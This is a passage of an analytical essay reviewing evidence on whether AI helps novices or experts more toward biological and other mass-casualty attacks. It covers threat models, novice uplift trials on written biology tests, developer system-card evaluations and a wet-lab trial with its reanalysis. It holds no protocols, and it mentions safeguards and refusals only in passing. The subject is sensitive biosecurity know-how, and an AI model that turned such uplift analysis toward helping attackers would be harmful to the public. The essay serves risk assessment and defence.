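Expertise may have protected people through the morals taught alongside it, as well as by being difficult to acquire. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (July 2026), Schneier argues that doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to blow up bridges, yet they hardly ever do, because their long training also teaches a moral code. AI gives the ability to people who lack the skill, belong to no profession and follow none of its rules.

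Amodei similarly argues from self-interest that a person with a doctorate and a career has a lot to lose. A third possibility is that long training weeds out impulsive or disturbed people. All three effects would make trained offenders rare, and an AI that let people skip the training would bypass all three.

Trained offenders do exist, though. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an American army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, describes the letters as the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. If the FBI was right, the one person who overcame the skill barrier had also completed the training that is supposed to screen out people who would do harm. But a single case cannot show how often training screens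 them out.

The state programmes are stronger evidence against Schneier. Many trained scientists worked on Soviet biological weapons after their government had signed the treaty banning them. Basson was a doctor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts his programme as a failure, but Hymans notes that it supplied assassination weapons to death squads linked to the apartheid regime. Aum's doctor and virologist worked for a leader who wanted to start the apocalypse. Professional ethics seem to give way fairly easily when people are also loyal to a government or a cult. They may be better at restraining someone acting alone, who has no organisation to tell him that the work is justified.

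Research on terrorists also gives little support to the idea that technical education makes people less dangerous than other education does. Gambetta and Hertog's *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009) found engineers among violent Islamists three to four times as often as their share of university students would predict. Their *Engineers of Jihad* also found that science and medicine graduates were overrepresented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world. The pattern depends on ideology, since engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where humanities and social science students are prominent. Gambetta and Hertog stress that any one Muslim engineer's chance of becoming a violent Islamist is still minuscule. Their figures compare graduates with other graduates, so they cannot show whether education as a whole makes people less violent. The engineers also did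 not necessarily use their training in attacks.

It is also unclear how much ethics scientists are explicitly taught. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes, only one of which reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. Most participants thought deliberate misuse very unlikely, and just one had been involved in a case of suspected misuse. Schneier could reply that people learn a profession's values from colleagues rather than guidelines. But doctors are a small group and murder is rare in general, so the rarity of murderous doctors does not show that medical training is the reason. To show that, we would have to compare doctors with similar people who had a doctor's abilities but no medical training, and until recently hardly any such people existed.

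### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Whether AI is more dangerous in the hands of a million novices or a hundred experts depends on how many steps lie between intention and harm. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson model an attack or accident as a chain of stages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises these stages as a malicious or misguided intention, a biological idea, the work of making it real, and release.

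Sandberg and Nelson use "power" for an actor's overall ability and resources. They assume that it follows a power law, so that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost nothing to almost certain. If N(x) actors have power x and each passes a step with probability s(x), then the number expected to complete n equally hard, independent steps is

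N(x) × s(x)ⁿ.

In a hypothetical case, a million weak actors and a hundred strong ones all try, and the weak actors have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step while the strong ones have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Weak actors who finish | Strong actors who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |

With two steps, nearly all the danger comes from weak actors, but with five or more it comes mostly from strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson's main result fits the second case, since they find that a powerful actor would probably be responsible if an event happened, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They add that weak actors can quickly become the greater danger as the number of steps falls.

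Better odds at each step have a similar effect. If AI raised the weak actors' chance from 10% to 30% at all five steps, about 2,430 of them would finish instead of 10. If it raised their chance at only one step, 30 would finish, still fewer than the strong actors. A tool that helps a little with every step can therefore matter much more than one that helps a lot with a single step, provided the steps are independent and none is much harder than the rest.

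When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who can finish. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for the most catastrophic kinds of agent, one late step is vastly harder than the others, and that neither better biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If he is right, only well-funded programmes that intend harm are a threat, and the spread of skills to amateurs hardly matters. His conclusion depends on how hard that step is, which nobody has measured, and he does not extend it to smaller attacks. Nelson herself has since warned against too much attention to individuals. She and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the American defence agency that deals with such weapons, write that the focus on a "lone wolf" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction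 to AI and Biotech*).

Experts disagree about how many people already have the necessary skills. Olvera asked two of them to estimate how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and more with the private sector included. Montague estimated between 40 and 70, mainly because he thought one technical stage was harder and that few people could work for long without anyone noticing.

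The invented example also assumed that everyone tries. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) separately guesses the ability and willingness of three groups of people. Multiplying each group's size by both guesses gives that group's share of the attempts by people with enough laboratory skill, before subtracting any that the police stop.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science or engineering degree | Others |
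|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Have the skill without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of skilled attempts without AI | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Share if AI gives strong help | 9% | 69% | 21% |

In the last row, Righetti supposes an AI good enough to coach people in both laboratory work and planning. Most of the danger then shifts from the PhDs to the much larger group with ordinary degrees, even though Righetti assumes PhDs are by far the most likely to try. Schneier's argument would suggest the opposite about who is likely to try. These rates are guesses about something that has almost never happened, and a strong ethical filter among PhDs would make their share of the danger even smaller.

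Sources also disagree about willingness in general. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that many people would want to cause a catastrophe and that technical limits have mostly held them back. The laboratory professionals Olvera interviewed put more weight on choice. They think attackers usually prefer guns and bombs because biological weapons are hard to aim or time, and that AI makes conventional attacks easier to plan as well.

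People's willingness to try can also change with how difficult they think it is. Righetti assumes that AI would double the rate at which people without a biology PhD try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. After years of failure, Asahara decided that the Americans had been calling them simple to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

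## Trials on written and computer tasks

Researchers can test whether AI helps novices by giving them hard biology problems, letting some of them use AI and marking the answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this with eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and involved no laboratory work. Most of the researchers worked for SecureBio or for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers.

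### Novices with AI and without it

Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, spent two months on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did two sets of coding tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to work with or without AI. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest coding task. People working with AI could use several of the leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers.

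Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, so it overstates the change in accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was a little over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, a ratio of roughly 3.5. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to a final accuracy between 12% and 27%. Throughout that range, AI more than doubled the novices' accuracy, but they still got almost three-quarters or more of the answers wrong.

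This is strong evidence that AI helps the least skilled people do better on written tests, though it depends heavily on a few participants. The ten non-scientists account for nearly 400 attempts at problems, and the 47 others for about 60. Some participants had also helped test AI models before, so they may have been better at using them than the average person.

Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the longest task, where they scored 53% and the novices without AI scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the work AI helps with most, which is finding the right source. But after analysing what participants wrote about the other tasks, they concluded that AI had helped more by correcting errors than by gathering information.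 These explanations do not fit together very well, and the trial was not designed to test which is right.

Four of the eight sets had scores from human experts, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25% and the experts 33%. The change in the expertise gap can be calculated for two of the sets.

| | Virology Capabilities Test | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test |
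|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| Ratio of expert to novice, before | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Ratio of expert to novice, after | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Gap in percentage points, before | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| Gap in percentage points, after | −5.5 | −10.3 |

On both measures, novices started out behind the experts but outscored them once they had AI. But only the novices ever had AI, so the "after" rows compare novices with AI to experts without it. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take an hour and a half. The table therefore shows that a novice with AI can outscore an expert working quickly without it, but not how much of the gap would remain if both had AI, as they do outside the trial.

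### When the AI does better than its user

The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, against 25% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the figures were 61% and 42%. Novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, by 28% to 21%. This result is only weak evidence that human involvement helps, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

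The novices often lost marks that the AI would have earned for them, because they overruled its correct answers or chose badly among several models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. In one sense, this makes a stronger case for levelling than the headline figure. If someone can beat an expert by copying the AI's answers, knowledge of biology no longer matters to the score, much as a musketeer's strength did not affect how hard his bullet hit. The measured uplift would also be too low, since it includes mistakes that novices could learn to avoid.

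But an expert can copy the AI's answers too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, while a novice working alone scores 5 and a virologist working alone scores 22. If both copy everything from the AI, both score 50 and the gap disappears. If the novice copies everything but the virologist notices and corrects 20 of the AI's 50 mistakes, the virologist scores 70 and the novice 50. The ratio between their scores then falls from 4.4 to 1.4, but the gap grows from 17 points to 20. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how well experts can spot the AI's errors, and Zhang and colleagues could not measure that because their experts worked without AI.

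Novices were poor at spotting errors. About 83% of those with AI tried to check what it told them, but when they said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Such errors can do more damage in a long project than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A mistake made confidently early in a project can ruin everything that follows, and a person who always defers to the AI has no way to find it.

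Models have improved a lot since that trial. Experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. A novice who submitted that model's answers would therefore far outscore the average expert. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with programming, leading models match or beat human experts when refused requests are excluded. On short written questions, novices who can get the AI to answer now have little disadvantage compared with experts.

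Safeguards partly determine whether people can get an AI to answer. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The precise number is not very reliable, because it came from software that classified what participants wrote, and the software also recorded AI refusals for 22% of the participants who had no AI. Developers have since tightened their safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that passes requests about virology and toxicology to a different model, Claude Opus 5.

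### From single questions to whole plans

An attack plan is much harder to get right than a set of separate questions, because every stage has to work. Amazon tested one of its models on such plans before release, with help from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. For this study, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with a little relevant coursework but no degree, and split them between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some planned with the model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some drafted a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

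Gupta and colleagues called uplift "material" only if scores improved by at least a tenth of the scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for people who started from scratch and for people who revised an earlier draft. The model gave material uplift only in the radiological scenario. Amazon then trained the model further and improved its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

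Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Part of the difference probably comes from the strict threshold, which a real but modest improvement would fail, and part may come from the different models used. The most interesting possible explanation, consistent with both results, is that AI makes novices much better at answering questions but not much better at putting together a plan. Good instruction on some parts of a plan does not help much if the novice gets other parts wrong. In the biological scenario, experts judged that 19% of the plans made with AI reflected instruction as good as an expert's, but the plans still did not improve enough to meet the threshold.

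The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a similar result from a much smaller trial, and it should count for very little. Ten novices wrote a plan with a new model called Beam and ten with an existing one, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the trial couldn't measure uplift from either model. At most it could show that the two were about equally useful, and even that evidence is weak because each group had only ten people and one score was extreme.

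No one carried out any of these plans. Anthropic warns that there is a large gap between writing even a protocol with a perfect score and carrying it out, which is difficult even for experts. The review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' result with a much weaker one from a trial in a real laboratory, and suggests that AI may help far more with digital work than with physical work.

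### Do trained people gain more?

To find out whether AI helps trained people more than novices, a trial needs novices with and without AI and trained people with and without AI, all doing the same tasks. Of the trials described here, only OpenAI's, from January 2024, had all four groups. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and graders scored everyone's work on planning tasks out of 10.

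The experts gained more from AI than the students did. Their accuracy rose by 0.88 points, compared with 0.25 for students, and their completeness rose by 0.82, compared with 0.41. This widened the expertise gap by 0.63 points in accuracy and 0.41 in completeness. However, none of the gains was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each of the four groups, the differences between the experts' and students' gains are even less certain. The result is a reason to take seriously the idea that AI helps experts more, but hardly more than that, because GPT-4 is now far behind current models.

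RAND's trial from the same month found less. According to Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. The difference in how workable the plans were had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. The teams with AI used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. Fifteen teams were also far too few to compare people with different amounts of training.

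Since then, the most detailed evidence on trained people has come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its tests of each new model. In these trials, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure already in the scientific literature. Anthropic reported that participants using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

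For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted critical failures, meaning mistakes that would guarantee that the whole procedure failed. The marking scheme had 18 points where one could occur. The 12 biologists who used the model made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. The average was 6.6 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 with the still earlier Opus 4.5. Oddly, the group using the newer of these two did worse. The Opus 4.5 group had four days for their 16 hours of work and the others had three, which may explain the difference, but with about ten people in each group it could easily be chance.

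Nobody in any of these groups wrote a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. If people had an equal and independent chance of getting each of the 18 points right, an average of 6.6 failures would mean that about one protocol in 3,700 had none. An average of 4.3 would raise this to about one in 140, and 1.8 to about one in seven. Real mistakes are not independent, since a careless person makes several, so the true chances are probably higher. Still, this rough calculation shows why a better average score may be a poor guide to how many people would succeed, and why the next improvement of the same size could matter much more than the last.

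Mythos Preview also did the task without a human user and averaged 4.0 critical failures in five attempts, slightly better than the biologists who had its help. Zhang and colleagues' novices also did worse than the AI they were using, so a doctorate in biology was apparently not enough to prevent this. But the biologists were not necessarily experts in this procedure, and five attempts are very few.

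In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Specialists in virology and weapons defence who tested the model separately produced largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. I would give that comparison limited weight, because Anthropic also assumes that such specialists could find a credible route without AI.

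Several of the specialists independently said that the model helped them most in the subjects they knew least about, which suggests that novices gain more. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people outside their own field can't see the model's mistakes. But when chemists tested the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more scientific expertise got more out of it. Both observations could be true if novices improve the most but experts still end up with better plans.

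### Specialists against generalists

Anthropic came closer to a direct test of levelling with a defensive exercise. Teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each team had Claude Mythos 5 and paired a PhD-level biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, two of them at a world-leading level, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

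That is a bold conclusion to draw from six teams. If specialists and generalists were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result does make a large remaining advantage for specialists unlikely. But no team did the task without AI, so the trial didn't measure how far apart the two groups would have been without it. The graders guessed that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but the trial didn't test this.

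When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better overall than the three generalist teams. Graders could not reliably tell specialists' work from generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic thinks the specialists did better because they noticed small technical problems. For example, they saw that some of the proposed defences would interfere with one another, which the model had not mentioned. Across its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

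More recent results are broadly similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes results from a newer exercise in which a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If no plan is very feasible, a small gap between specialists and generalists may only mean that the task was too hard for both.

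All the "generalists" in these exercises had doctorates in biology, so the results are evidence that AI can replace a specialist's knowledge for someone who already thinks like a scientist. They don't show how someone without scientific training would do. The exercises were also very small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological (CB) risks, urges the company to run larger evaluations with human participants.

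Studies of ordinary work have found clearer evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled became both faster and better, while the best became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The gap narrowed because the AI had been trained on the company's own conversations and its suggestions spread the habits of the best agents. This fits the gunpowder comparison, and the sample was far larger than in any of the biology trials. But customers' problems tend to repeat and agents learn within minutes whether an answer worked, whereas a novice planning something difficult and rarely attempted has neither advantage.

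### Which uplift matters more

Some people who study these trials think researchers spend too much effort on novices. They argue that trained people are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, so a little help could be enough for them, while a novice could improve several times over and still fail. Trained people can also ask better questions and recognise bad answers. If they are right, trained people will become dangerous first, and a warning based on novices' success will come too late. Under Anthropic's 18-point marking scheme, for example, going from ten critical failures to five is a bigger improvement than going from one to none, but only the second results in a protocol that might work.

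Anthropic's policy now treats the two kinds of uplift separately. The company assumes that its strongest models could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons, and protects the models accordingly. The policy sets a second threshold for models that could replace a world-leading specialist in developing new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams.

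But novices far outnumber experts. Righetti's guesses about the size and willingness of each group imply about 13 times as many would-be attackers among people with a science or engineering degree as among biology PhDs with laboratory training. An AI that raised the degree holders' chance of having the necessary skill by one percentage point would therefore add as much danger as one that raised the PhDs' chance by 13 points. A one-point rise among the 200 million people with neither qualification would be equivalent to a 44-point rise among the PhDs.

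On these numbers, help for experts would have to be many times more effective than help for novices to matter more, and nothing in the trials suggests that it is. But the calculation assumes that novices' chance of success rises by a whole percentage point. If their chance stays at zero, it makes no difference how many novices there are. AI has clearly raised novices' chance of success above zero on single questions, but even PhD-level biologists with Mythos Preview had not succeeded on complete protocols.

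The people between the two extremes may matter most, because there are millions of them and they start with some knowledge. Anthropic asked a group of its own science and engineering fellows to plan with Mythos 5.1, which gives a hint of how such people might do. The model did much of the design work, and the fellows found that it criticized their weak ideas. But graders rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had needed their own expertise to ask the model useful questions. The test had no comparison group without AI, so it is unknown how much of that limited success came from the model.

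## Trials with novices in a laboratory

Written trials cannot show how much AI helps a beginner at the laboratory bench. The best evidence comes from the trial by Hong and colleagues, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet, though they did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, says many experts had expected AI to help more.

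### How the trial worked

The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main laboratory skills, but they were not typical of the general public. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115 on average, compared with a population average of 100.

All participants took a safety course and a four-hour course in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do for someone the filters did not stop.

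The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble DNA, and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The fifth task was to measure an amount of RNA.

For each task, the researchers gave participants a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find a method themselves. They also had to pick their materials from a list that included things they did not need. They worked alone for eight weeks and could try each task as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post questions, and they could not study between sessions. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. Four people in the internet group admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally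 used AI, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

The money came from two charitable funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Nine people finished

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

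Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31 people) would finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

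If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think AI helped people finish. But a trial this small would often have shown no significant difference even if AI had helped a good deal, so "no significant difference" is a much weaker finding than "no effect".

The result is better evidence against a very large effect, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is 2.62, which is below the estimated benefit of AI to novices on written biology tests.

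### Results for each task

More people succeeded at the separate tasks, so those results are easier to interpret. The AI group did better on four of the five.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
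| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The closest is cell culture (keeping cells alive), where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Luck alone would give the AI group a lead at least that big about 6% of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5% cutoff.

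Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But excluding the other 25 people makes this comparison less reliable, because it can undo the balance that random assignment created between the groups. The researchers also tested four tasks without using a stricter threshold for significance. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

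The timing makes the cell culture result more convincing. Half of the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for the internet group. People with AI also needed fewer attempts. AI gave the most usable help on this task because participants could follow its step-by-step instructions.

The AI group did better than the internet group on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on all three together. So few people finished all three that chance is enough to explain this. Participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting the virus task, so the finishers were the people who passed both the virus task and the DNA task. If success at one had no bearing on success at the other, multiplying the two pass rates would give 2.8% for the AI group and 2.2% for the internet group. If the people who passed each task had overlapped as much as possible, the rates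 would have been about 16% and 12%. The actual rates, 5.2% and 6.6%, fell between these two cases.

The actual results fell between the predictions of the two simple rules, that success rates multiply across stages or that overall success depends on the weakest stage. People who succeeded at one hard task were apparently more likely to succeed at the other, though nine finishers are too few to measure this well. This pattern is a reason not to assume that modest improvements at each stage will multiply into a huge one over a whole project.

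### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from so few successes. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio from the same model was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

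These are probably the trial's best summary figures, and they suggest modest help. But the researchers turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the one they had planned. Analysts who have already seen the data have more freedom to choose a method that gives an interesting answer, even if they act in good faith. This is less of a worry here because the alternative models the team tried gave broadly similar pooled results.

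The team also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group did better at every step except the last step of the DNA task, where the internet group did slightly better.

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so a group that gets an early lead will tend to keep it for several steps. Some of the early steps were also very easy, such as starting the task or asking for any materials. In the DNA task, people with AI asked for materials sooner but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as people without it. A fairer measure is the probability that AI helped people get further in each task, which the researchers estimated at between 81% and 96%.

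Getting further without finishing could still matter, because someone who reaches a late step in eight weeks might finish in twelve. The trial stopped too soon to show how many of the extra people who reached the late steps would have succeeded with more time.

### Did AI level the novices?

The trial included only novices, so it cannot show whether AI narrowed the gap between novices and experts in laboratory work. It does offer a little evidence about differences among novices. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the abstract reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success. Judging from the two groups' success rates, access to the best AI models of the day multiplied the odds by a similar amount, about 1.8.

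If AI levelled its users as the musket levelled strong and weak men, the reasoning score should have mattered less in the AI group. Hong and colleagues found that it mattered about equally in both groups, but their estimate was so imprecise that AI could have halved or doubled the importance of reasoning ability without the trial detecting it. They also found no clear evidence that AI was more useful to people with less experience of biology.

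### Why people preferred YouTube

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This ranking somewhat understates how useful AI was, because people in the AI group split their votes for AI among several models, while YouTube had no close rival. They also used AI more often than any single website, averaging 23 prompts a day.

Still, between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

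YouTube was probably popular because some laboratory skills are easier to copy than to read about. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like. Jacob de Gheyn's 1607 drawings similarly showed musketeers how to handle their weapons, and like the videos, they supplemented practice. An AI that accepts photographs could in principle also comment on the user's own work, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

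Hong and colleagues found no clear pattern in cell culture of participants doing better when they used AI more. Neither those who exchanged more text with it nor those who uploaded more images were significantly more likely to succeed. Heavier use could still be useful, because people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would obscure any benefit.

More than half of the beginners in the internet group learned to keep human cells alive in eight weeks, without a teacher or AI. Biologists usually learn this from someone more experienced, and it is a standard example of tacit knowledge. At least for this skill, the result gives some support to the view that "tacit" often means a few weeks' practice. The other two core tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus,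 but only 18% and 12% did.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

When the trial came out, some people took it as proof that AI cannot replace practical skill, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tried to work out which explanation was right. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task.

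In this task, people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable way to join them, which they could do at a computer before starting any lab work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, so it appeared that the other 44 had known what to do and failed at the lab work.

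The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified people by what they had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right pieces, and four of those had joined them by an unsuitable method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

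Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models' mistakes may partly explain why AI helped so little overall. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, while participants had no trouble getting usable instructions for cell culture. These wrong answers may help explain why the DNA task was the only one at which the AI group did worse. The novices without AI, 14 of 76 of whom succeeded, had no confident wrong answers from a model to follow.

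The 41% figure should be read with caution, however, because the 29 people were not a random sample. They had solved a difficult puzzle that 31 others had failed, so they were probably more careful, better at checking what the AI told them, or better at reasoning in general. These qualities would also help at the bench, so the 31 might have done much worse there even if given the right answer. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the 31 would have done, which is why they say "as high as".

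Classifying people by their last attempt could also make the hands-on step look easier than it was. Someone might choose correctly at first, make a mistake at the bench, wrongly blame the choice and switch to something else. The reanalysis would count that person as having chosen badly rather than having failed at the bench work. The error could also go the other way, since someone who found the right answer only in the last week would have had little time to practise.

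Good advice at this step could have raised the AI group's success rate from 16% to roughly 32%. The higher figure assumes that all 60 people chose correctly and 41% of them succeeded, so that about 25 people finished the task instead of 12. If the 31 who chose badly would have failed anyway, the rate would have stayed at 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so even on the optimistic assumption, the AI group's rate would have been a little under twice as high. That would be a real benefit, but smaller than the one AI gives on written tests.

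Both explanations for the trial's result are therefore partly right. Wrong advice, or wrong choices that the AI failed to prevent, stopped up to 31 people before their practical skill could make a difference. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach also failed, and correct advice about what to use would not have helped them.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which is important because beginners often don't know what to ask. The researchers expect that a trial with current models could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable for steps that people can work out on a computer, but less certain for the hands-on steps that follow, because once the advice is right, the main limit is the user's manual skill.

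### The pilot at Los Alamos

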